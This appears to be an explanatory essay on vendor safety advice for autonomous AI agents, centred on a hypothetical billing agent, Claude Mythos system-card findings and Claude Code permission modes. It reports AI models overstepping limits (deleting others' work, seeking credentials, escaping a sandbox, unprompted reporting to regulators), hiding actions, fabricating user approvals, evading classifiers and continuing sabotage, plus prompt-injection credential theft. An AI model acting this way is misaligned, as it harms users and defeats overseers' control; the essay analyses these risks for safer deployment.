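# Vendor safety guidance for customers who deploy highly autonomous AI agents

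## AI agents, their autonomy, and who controls what

An AI agent is an AI model that plans, uses tools and acts in a loop until a task is done, with little or no step-by-step instruction. A chatbot leaves a person to act on its answers, but an agent given a goal, such as fixing a bug or reconciling a month of invoices, runs commands, edits files and sends messages itself, then checks the results and retries whatever failed. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and businesses have since tried them in customer service, sales and finance.

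Vendors, the companies that develop the models or sell the agent products, also publish advice on running agents safely. It covers which actions a person should approve beforehand, what access to withhold, and where not to leave an agent unsupervised. The customer, the organisation or person that deploys the agent, then chooses its access and settings. How much the advice can achieve depends a good deal on which parts of an agent each side controls.

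### The four components

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 policy post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the surrounding software and instructions that give the model its tools, rules and permissions. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a database. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach there. Anthropic illustrates this with an agent that files travel expenses. The model reads the photographed receipt, a rule in the harness can forbid it to submit anything without the user's confirmation, and it could not file the claim without a connection to the expense software. The same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

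Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, divides the system slightly differently. Liu uses "environment" only for the files, browsers and databases the agent works on, and separately calls the product through which a vendor delivers the agent the "platform". More importantly for customers, Liu argues that harness settings are governance decisions as well as engineering ones, because they determine which actions need approval and what a credential gives access to. Liu also cites WildClawBench, a benchmark in which the same task can have different results when the harness changes but the tasks and workspace stay the same. Customers can therefore learn only part of what the finished agent will do by testing the model alone.

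A model's developer has almost all the control over it. A customer can often choose the model but cannot retrain it or inspect its inner workings. Very often, the company selling the agent cannot either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Control of the harness varies more. OpenAI built both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and ran the agent on a virtual computer that it hosted, so the user controlled little. HubSpot, a business software company, gave customers much more control over its Breeze agents. It took the models from OpenAI and supplied the templates and the orchestration, while the customer filled in the prompts, chose the permissions and decided which actions needed approval. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent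 as a joint product that neither side fully controls, because the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

The customer mostly controls the agent's tools and environment, unless the vendor hosts the agent. The customer connects the inbox or database and issues the credentials, though outside firms may run the connected services. End users, such as an employee who gives the agent a task, usually control only the request and their answer when the agent asks for approval.

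### A billing agent, and three measures of autonomy

Suppose a company selling subscriptions lets an agent maintain its billing system. The agent corrects invoices, merges duplicate accounts and reads customers' emails about disputed charges. It works at night, when nobody is there to approve individual actions. Its database credential allows it to read, change and delete customer records.

The term "highly autonomous" covers at least three measures, and an agent can score high on one and low on another.

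Autonomy can mean the number of steps an agent takes without approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that this level is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can run under close approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the decision to the organisation that deploys the agent, whose "allowed autonomy level" expresses how much accountability it is willing to assume. The billing company has put itself in the observer's role, though it is unclear whether anyone is observing at night.

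Breadth of access is a separate matter. Safin and Balta (2026) grade it in five levels in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. At the lowest level, the model only reasons over text that someone gives it. In the middle, it can read outside sources but not change anything. The billing agent belongs at the highest level, where the model can make payments and update authoritative records.

The remaining measure is reversibility. Safin and Balta treat it as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it, and they seem right to. A deleted record is no easier to restore because a manager approved the deletion. A backup would make it easier, but the company has to arrange one itself, and it helps only if the agent's credential cannot delete the backup too.

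As an agent takes more steps alone, people have fewer chances to correct it, so Safin and Balta argue that its access should shrink to what the model can handle reliably. They consider high autonomy workable for an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal page, because it cannot alter any official record. They think an agent that files contracts and writes to the official record at every step faces the highest barrier to deployment. Their account is qualitative and has no measurements behind it, but a customer could sensibly start by asking whether an unattended billing agent has more access than its model can handle reliably.

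Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some data on how customers combine the three. Claude scored nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents request, for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. About 80% of the calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible.

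The last figure, 0.8%, offers only limited reassurance. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a single job may involve dozens of small file edits, each counted as a separate call. A company that handles billing has a different mix of actions. Even at the same rate, 0.8% of a million calls is about 8,000.

### Security terms

The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it holds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes this from the likelihood of a failure. Anthropic's engineers write that better training has reduced the likelihood, while each new kind of access has increased the possible damage. A billing agent with access to the whole customer database could damage all of it, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

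Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The *least privilege* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies the rule both to users and to processes acting on their behalf, so it covered software long before AI agents existed. Correcting an invoice requires permission to change a record but probably not to delete one, and the company could have issued a narrower credential. Anthropic makes the same point about databases, saying that a customer can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to a live system.

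A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. It would keep the billing agent out of the company's payroll files but do little to protect the customer records, because the company has deliberately given the agent access to them. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it, so it works only if someone is there and reads it.

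In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. The billing agent reads email from strangers, and one of them could hide an instruction to cancel a debt in a complaint. An attacker can also work through a compromised tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component inside a customer-support agent and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation in that scenario had granted broad access at start-up and never checked it again.

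With these terms it is possible to set out who chose what in the billing case.

| Component | What the vendor chose | What the customer chose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How to train it, including when it should stop and ask; which test results to publish | Which model or product to buy |
| Harness | The default permissions; whether users can switch permission prompts off | The agent's instructions; switching the prompts off for the night run |
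| Tools | Which connections the product supports, and how finely a customer can limit each | Connecting the database and the inbox; issuing a credential that can delete |
| Environment | Whether a sandbox comes with the product, and whether it is on by default | Using the live database instead of a copy; where the backups are; who watches |

If the agent deleted every account, both the customer and the vendor would very likely have contributed, because the customer turned off the prompts and the vendor provided the setting that allowed it. Where one company sells the product and another developed the model, the two share the vendor's part of the control, and the customer may have a contract with only one of them.

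### Four kinds of guidance

Vendors' advice reaches customers in four forms, which differ a great deal in how binding they are.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some cards contain advice to customers, such as Anthropic's warning about its model Claude Mythos Preview. This advice creates no obligation by itself. It also tends to concern the model more than the agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they studied.

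Product documentation explains settings, such as how to restrict a credential or turn on a sandbox, and recommends some of them. Customers can normally disregard the recommendations, but a contract can change that. OpenAI's *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, require businesses that build on its programming interface to use it only "in accordance with the applicable documentation". It is hard to tell how far this makes the recommendations mandatory, since documentation mixes instructions with tips.

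Policy frameworks state the principles a vendor intends to follow in building its agents. They do not bind customers, and they bind the vendor only loosely, since it can revise them at any time. They are useful mainly because outsiders can compare the products with the stated aims.

Vendors' contract terms are binding. OpenAI's terms for its personal agents, called Dots, and for related features make the customer responsible for the agent's actions and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers, limit their use or cut off their access if it suspects a violation. The policy is contractually binding because Anthropic incorporates it by reference into other agreements, such as its terms for schools.

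The *Usage Policy* also requires human review of Claude's recommendations in certain high-risk areas. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. This rule would not obviously cover merging duplicate accounts, but it would apply if the billing agent began recommending cuts to a customer's credit line, because Anthropic lists credit decisions among those areas.

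Outside such areas, the binding texts can be vague. OpenAI requires "appropriate limits" but doesn't specify any. A company that wants to know exactly what to do has to consult the documentation, most of which isn't binding.

### Why vendors leave part of the decision to customers

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) lists five aims: human control, transparency, alignment with human values and expectations, privacy, and security. The company presents these as principles it will try to follow, and describes the tension between autonomy and oversight as central to agent design. For example, an agent that manages a firm's expenses might find that the firm spends too much on software subscriptions, but the firm would probably want a person to approve any cancellations.

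A developer cannot settle such cases in advance for every firm. Anthropic concludes that the right balance "varies dramatically across scenarios" and probably calls for a mix of built-in and adjustable controls. For example, its coding agent, Claude Code, had cautious defaults at the time that customers could adjust. It could read files in its working directory without asking but had to ask before changing code or systems, and users could grant it lasting permission for routine tasks.

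The April 2026 follow-up bases its guidance more on the limits of Anthropic's own defences. The company trains its models to recognise prompt injection, monitors traffic for attacks and has outside testers try to break its systems. It concedes that even together these measures guarantee nothing, so it encourages customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. An attacker who gets past the model can use only the access that the customer has granted the agent.

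Anthropic adds that some questions are matters of preference that only the user can answer. An agent that stopped to ask all of them would lose most of its usefulness, but it would sometimes misread what the user wanted if it never stopped. The company trains Claude to pause when a task is ambiguous, so the customer's oversight depends partly on behaviour the vendor has trained. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

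In the same study, Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group a customer's separate requests into one agent's session, or tell whether the financial trades Claude orders ever take place. A vendor that cannot distinguish real trades from simulated ones is poorly placed to decide which trades need human approval.

I find these arguments persuasive for what the customer knows best, such as which records matter and whether a backup exists.

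They are weaker on what the vendor knows best, such as how often the model misreads an instruction or obeys an injected one. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 products they studied had no published results from internal safety tests. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight of the index's safety categories. But Anthropic acknowledges that no rigorous standard exists for comparing agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the tests companies run on their own systems. The billing company can work out for itself how much damage a mass deletion would do, but it has to rely largely on the vendor to know how likely one is.

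## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also warned them that the model might do something drastic to finish a task, even when working for a well-meaning customer.

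In the system card, Anthropic urged these outside users not to use the model for any work in which a reckless step might cause "hard-to-reverse harms". It calls a step reckless when the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety limits. It added that auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier decides most permission requests for the user, seemed to reduce the risk substantially but would not remove it. A few pages later, Anthropic more mildly asked Glasswing members to remain cautious about running the model unmonitored where it could cause significant harm.

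Under the stronger wording, a customer should not deploy the model where it could cause irreversible damage, even with monitoring. The milder wording implies that monitoring could make such a deployment acceptable. The difference is probably loose drafting rather than policy, but a customer running a well-monitored agent on a live database could draw opposite conclusions from the two passages.

### The incidents and the tests

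The warning came mainly from Anthropic's own use of the model. Staff who used early versions extensively observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published an employee's internal technical material on a public site against the employee's wishes. Early versions also searched for credentials they hadn't been given, sometimes successfully, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. In one test, the model was told to try to break out of a secured computer. It succeeded, then posted details on public web pages without being asked.

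After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own. That distinction matters a great deal for some long-term risks, but less to the researchers whose evaluations disappeared.

Such behaviour was very uncommon. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Nearly all the significant incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version, and outside partners in a small pilot reported no serious incidents. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The clearest theme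 in staff feedback was that the model kept pushing ahead with a task when it hit an obstacle and should have waited for a person.

Anthropic also tested for destructive behaviour by placing the model partway through a task in a simulated production system, under time pressure and with no human to consult. The task was hard to finish without side effects. The billing agent would be in much the same position at two in the morning. The final Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs. In another 0.5%, it failed by giving up before it had properly looked for a safe alternative. Earlier Claude models had higher rates of both failures.

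The 0.3% comes from a test in which a second model invents the result of each command, so nothing real can break, and it is not a forecast for a live database. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it privately considered whether it was being tested. Those transcripts came from different scenarios, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

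Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on one test. An outside tester gave models transcripts in which they had apparently already begun to undermine a piece of safety research. The later of two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The test is artificial because, in real use, a model would have to begin the sabotage itself before it could continue. But the result gives some support to Anthropic's warning about unmonitored use, because a long unattended run leaves more time for early misbehavior to develop.

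Anthropic's attempt to catch such problems in advance had mostly failed. Before letting staff use the model as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours, which it had not done with earlier models, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. Anthropic's automated tester had not imitated very long sessions well. The worst actions were also so rare that catching one required many transcripts, and limiting access to a few testers had reduced the variety of work the model did.

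A customer's own trial would run into the same problem. Suppose a model does something destructive in one job out of 10,000. A company that tries it on 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Few customers could match the amount of internal use that exposed these incidents, so the vendor has a strong reason to share what it learned, even in general terms.

### Rate, volume and damage

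Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report that accompanied the card, describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released. It therefore seems odd that this model came with such a warning.

Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a climbing guide. An expert guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because the expert leads harder climbs in more remote places. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. It also tends to choose less intuitive methods, so casual oversight misses more, and users have an incentive to watch it less because it is reliable. The commentator Mowshowitz makes the same argument in *Claude Mythos* and adds that users will probably give such a model more complex and important work.

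The argument is essentially that expected damage equals the fraction of actions that are harmful, times the number of actions, times the average damage per harmful action. All the figures in this table are invented to illustrate the billing case.

| Use of the billing agent | Actions per month | Harmful actions | Average damage | Expected damage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, corrects invoices only | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $100 | $1,000 |
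| Newer model, same job | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Newer model, whole billing system, unattended | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Newer model, same workload, no power to delete or merge | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $2,000 |

In the same job, the newer model cuts the expected loss to a tenth. The loss rises to forty times the original figure only when the company, reassured by the lower error rate, gives the agent twenty times as much work and lets it do twenty times as much damage per mistake. Removing the agent's permission to delete and merge reduces the expected loss to $2,000 without changing the model. A tenfold drop in the error rate offsets a tenfold increase in the amount of work multiplied by the damage per mistake, and any expansion beyond that makes the expected loss higher than it was with the older model.

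Average losses understate the risk when the damage is permanent. Suppose each action an agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently destroying the customer database. At 20,000 actions a month, the company has roughly a 21% chance of losing the database within a year. A small firm might not survive that, even if its average monthly loss looked tolerable. This is the best argument for basing the advice on whether the damage can be reversed rather than on how often the model misbehaves.

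The multiplication also wrongly treats every action as equally risky. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions most often when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked it. The billing agent would therefore be most dangerous when a credential expires or the database stops responding. This complicates least privilege, because narrow access also gives the agent more obstacles to work around. The company therefore has to check that the narrow credential is the only one the agent can reach.

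### Applying the advice to the billing agent

Anthropic is unlikely to have offered Mythos Preview to a company that sells subscriptions, but a Glasswing member could have had a similar billing system. Under either wording of the warning, the night run described earlier is a bad idea because the agent can delete live records while nobody is watching. The company could conclude that it should remove the agent's ability to delete records, or at least keep a tested backup that the agent can't access, and that auto mode alone would not be enough.

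Anthropic does not define "hard-to-reverse". A backup can restore a deleted account, but nobody can unsend an email telling a customer that she owes $9,000, and a mistaken refund falls somewhere in between. The warning also gives no sum of money, number of records or length of unattended run above which a person should approve the agent's actions.

The warning also sets no standard for monitoring. Someone watching live could stop a mass deletion, but someone reading the log the next morning could only find out about it. The automated monitoring that Anthropic describes in the card ran offline, so it could detect these incidents but not prevent them. A customer who copied that arrangement would be monitoring its agent but could still lose the database.

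The card contains practical material that the warning leaves out. On a set of more than 100 coding tasks, Mythos Preview almost always avoided irreversible operations when its instructions told it to stop and ask about anything unclear, and to do nothing destructive without explicit approval. Customers write those instructions themselves, so Anthropic could have recommended the wording, with the caveat that such instructions did not always work in training and that early versions occasionally tried to get around an obstacle after the harness had warned them not to. An agent that stops to ask a question overnight will also sit idle until somebody arrives to answer it, so a company that bought it to work at night will be tempted to delete the instruction.

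Anthropic's own conduct may also have confused customers, who could reasonably wonder whether to follow its advice or its example. Anthropic writes that its staff came to use the model quite broadly, often with wider access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. But Anthropic knew the model far better than its customers did, and it had monitoring systems and specialists that most of them lack.

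The risk rating is also easy to misapply. The Anthropic risk update rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers the risk that the model autonomously exploits or tampers with a powerful organisation's systems in a way that makes much larger harms more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. It excludes honest mistakes, as well as dangers from use outside Anthropic, because the model was not on general release. An agent could therefore wipe out a customer's billing records without contradicting the rating.

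The warning's vagueness is easier to defend because its readers were organisations that protect critical software, whose staff know which of their systems they can restore. They may have needed only a general principle, and a list of settings might have encouraged them to stop thinking once they had completed it. But this defence applies only to a small, expert readership, and within about two months Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to everyone.

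### The advice as access widened

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had already advised users to be careful with prompts that invite the model to take bold action on its own initiative. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes an example of this behaviour. In a test set in a fictional drug company, the model found evidence of manipulated trial data and reported it to two US regulators and a newsroom, though its instructions were vague and nobody had told it to. Customers could follow the 2025 advice by rewording their prompts. They need to do more to follow the Mythos Preview warning, because it concerns where the agent runs and what it can damage there.

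On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this was less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards, mainly to block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. These safeguards make it harder for people to misuse the model, but they have no obvious effect on accidental damage, such as an agent ruining a database while trying to help its user.

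The recklessness had not gone away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which the company took internal sessions where Claude models had behaved destructively, cut each one off just before the damage, and let several models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated copy of the environment. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its actions tended to have wider effects, such as changes to shared databases instead of local code, and more often involved bypassing safety guardrails. Anthropic calls this "an apparent regression" but stresses that destructive behaviour was rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged. If the billing company's work resembled Anthropic's and it ran 50 sessions a night, about one session would be flagged every night or two, though many might involve nothing worse than a deleted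 file.

Pilot users reported rare cases in which Mythos 5 hallucinated that a user had requested or approved a potentially risky action. Anthropic's monitoring also caught an instance in which the model fabricated a user's confirmation and then went ahead. Permission prompts are therefore a much better control when the harness checks approvals independently than when it relies on the model to report them.

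Yet the card has no warning like April's in its executive summary, its key findings on alignment or its account of destructive actions, where customers would be most likely to look. Few of them would have seen a warning elsewhere in a document of more than 300 pages. In the launch post, which was more reassuring, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model. This was accurate for the broad automated audit, but Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 in the test of destructive behaviour.

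Public access was interrupted after June. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier models in the series.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Outside evaluators had caught those incidents, which Anthropic's internal tests had missed. An outside partner also found the new model reading files beyond its sandbox, which Anthropic judged to be low severity. The company acknowledged that its automated audit still covered very long tasks relatively thinly, much the same gap that had weakened the 24-hour review. The executive summary and key findings again contain no advice to keep the model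 away from irreversible harm.

Anthropic's September card calls auto mode "our strongest set of safeguards" in a passage about prompt injection in web browsers, where no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with auto mode on. Customers might have misread this as a retraction of the April warning, which concerned an agent that goes too far with no attacker involved. Anthropic's monitoring still caught rare cases of that problem, in which the model worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

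Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a large improvement across successive models, which Anthropic tested in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. The fall may be partly due to a correction to the training. While developing 5.1, Anthropic found that some training environments inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials, and it removed those environments from later runs.

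These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a well-behaved model had to accept failure, and few companies routinely give agents impossible tasks. Even so, the model crossed a boundary in more than 50 scenarios (3.1%). The 5.2 models also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remains low, but he regards such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes".

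Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises the new models as cheaper than the previous version and up to 30% faster, so customers will presumably use them for more work. The rate of reckless actions in the sandbox has fallen roughly twelvefold since June. Even if the rate in ordinary use fell as much, a customer could lose the whole benefit by having the agent take four times as many actions and giving it access to records worth three times as much.

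The timing also suggests that the improvement did not cause the warning to disappear from the summaries. The warning was already missing in June, when Anthropic's tests showed destructive behaviour about as often as in Mythos Preview and with wider effects. The large fall in the sandbox figure came five months later. The extra safeguards on the public version do not explain the disappearance either, since they were built to prevent misuse. Anthropic may have expected ordinary customers to get this kind of advice from the documentation of the products they used, such as Claude Code.

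## Claude Code: permission prompts, sandboxes and what users do with them

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files, use the network and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The developer picks a permission mode, which determines what the agent can do without asking, and can add a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* matches combinations of mode and sandbox to different kinds of work.

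### The settings, in order of autonomy

| Setting | What runs without a person's approval | Recommended for | Isolation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code | None |
| Plan | Reading and exploring; no edits until the user approves a plan | Studying code before changing it | None |
| Manual with the sandbox | Most commands that stay inside the sandbox | Local work with fewer prompts | The built-in sandbox |
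| Auto | Whatever the classifier doesn't block | Long tasks, fewer prompts | None, though a sandbox adds protection |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Fully unattended runs | A container, virtual machine or similar |

Manual mode gives the user the most control and requires the most attention. A developer who wants a bug fixed might have to approve an edit, a test run, another edit and another test run. A variant lets Claude Code edit project files without approval, and the developer reviews the changes afterwards.

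In plan mode, Claude Code investigates the code and proposes changes, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. The user then chooses whether to review each edit or let auto mode do the rest. A user who approves a plan to remove unused accounts and picks auto mode will probably never see the command that removes them.

The sandbox uses isolation features built into the operating system. By default, commands inside it can read files and write to the project folder, but they cannot use the network. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run most commands without asking, and Anthropic found that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The disadvantage is that the user must configure each new capability and make an exception to the sandbox's limits for any task that needs the network.

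In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the project without review, since developers normally keep past versions and can undo a bad edit. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse could lead to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier, because an attacker could have hidden instructions there.

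If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. As of March, unattended runs ended at that point because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic now says in its documentation that the run continues without the blocked action, so an unattended agent could keep looking for other routes for hours after reaching the limit. The company recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, and warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

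For unattended scripts, Anthropic also offers a mode in which Claude Code can take only harmless read-only actions and those the customer has approved in advance. It refuses everything else without waiting for approval. A company with a repetitive job such as correcting invoices would probably do better with this mode than with auto mode, because it could leave deletion out of the approved actions.

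In bypass permissions mode, Claude Code runs nearly everything without asking for permission. Anthropic tells customers to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, where Claude Code cannot damage the host system, and warns that it offers no protection against prompt injection. The command that turns it on contains the words "dangerously skip permissions". Claude Code shows a dialog asking users to accept responsibility for its unchecked actions only the first time they use the mode interactively. Even in this mode, it asks before running a command it recognises as deleting something like the user's entire home directory. Users can turn off that prompt too, with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously", but Anthropic advises this only where losing everything in the environment would be acceptable to the user.

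### Why the default changed

Claude Code originally started in manual mode. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also have approved 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless.

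Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the starting mode on the main individual and team plans. It is now the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, whose sessions still start in manual mode.

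Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence of fatigue. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were evidently willing to say no when they had something substantial to judge.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

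The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a live billing database would have more reason to read the prompts, so 13.6% may be too low for such engineers. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop over a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

The comparison from real use is weaker because users chose their own modes. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes are more likely to be serious, so some of the difference could come from the type of work.

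In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. In August it still advised customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although the default had changed by then. A customer who never reads the documentation used to get a prompt before a risky change, but now the classifier decides whether to allow it. This is less alarming because the classifier blocks production deployments by default.

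Customers who rely on the classifier also have to track changes to its rules. In March, Anthropic's list of blocked actions included pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that other developers build on. The current defaults generally allow this. Anthropic has also added many blocks, such as one on disabling tests that guard security. A company that wants a person to approve every push can add its own rule, which triggers a prompt even in auto mode.

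### The actions that auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on a shared server when the user might have meant only local copies. Auto mode caught about 83% of the 52 actions.

If Claude attempted 100 overeager actions, auto mode would let about 17 run, though the sample was so small that the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30. If misses were independent, a session with ten overeager actions would have about an 84% chance of at least one getting through.

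The earlier billing example assumed 20,000 actions a month, of which one in 1,000 was harmful. At Anthropic's measured rates, auto mode would miss three or four of the 20 harmful actions and block about 80 harmless ones. It would reduce the expected damage from $40,000 to about $6,800, which is still more than three times the expected loss if the company instead removed the agent's ability to delete and merge. Anthropic's rates come from coding, so they may not hold for invoices.

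The 17% miss rate partly reflects a decision to reduce false alarms. The classifier begins with a quick check that missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but lets more overeager actions through. Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff, though a company whose mistakes can't be undone might prefer the stricter first check alone.

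In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits in every version it tried.

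A sandbox limits the damage because its restrictions apply whether or not the user consented to an action. Anthropic's internal incident log includes agents that deleted branches on a remote server, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a production database. All three actions would normally need network access, so in a sandbox without it, each command would have failed even if the classifier had approved it. The 17 missed actions could still wreck the project folder, but a developer who keeps copies elsewhere would lose only recent work.

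In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prewritten prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that its model-based defences had nothing suspicious to catch because the instruction came from the user, and that only limits on files and network traffic could have prevented the theft. The company has since classed sending secrets to outside destinations as something the auto mode classifier is supposed never to approve, even at a user's request.

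By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside its built-in sandbox, subject to approval, so a tired user or a permissive rule can let the command run without the sandbox's protection. A strict setting turns these retries off.

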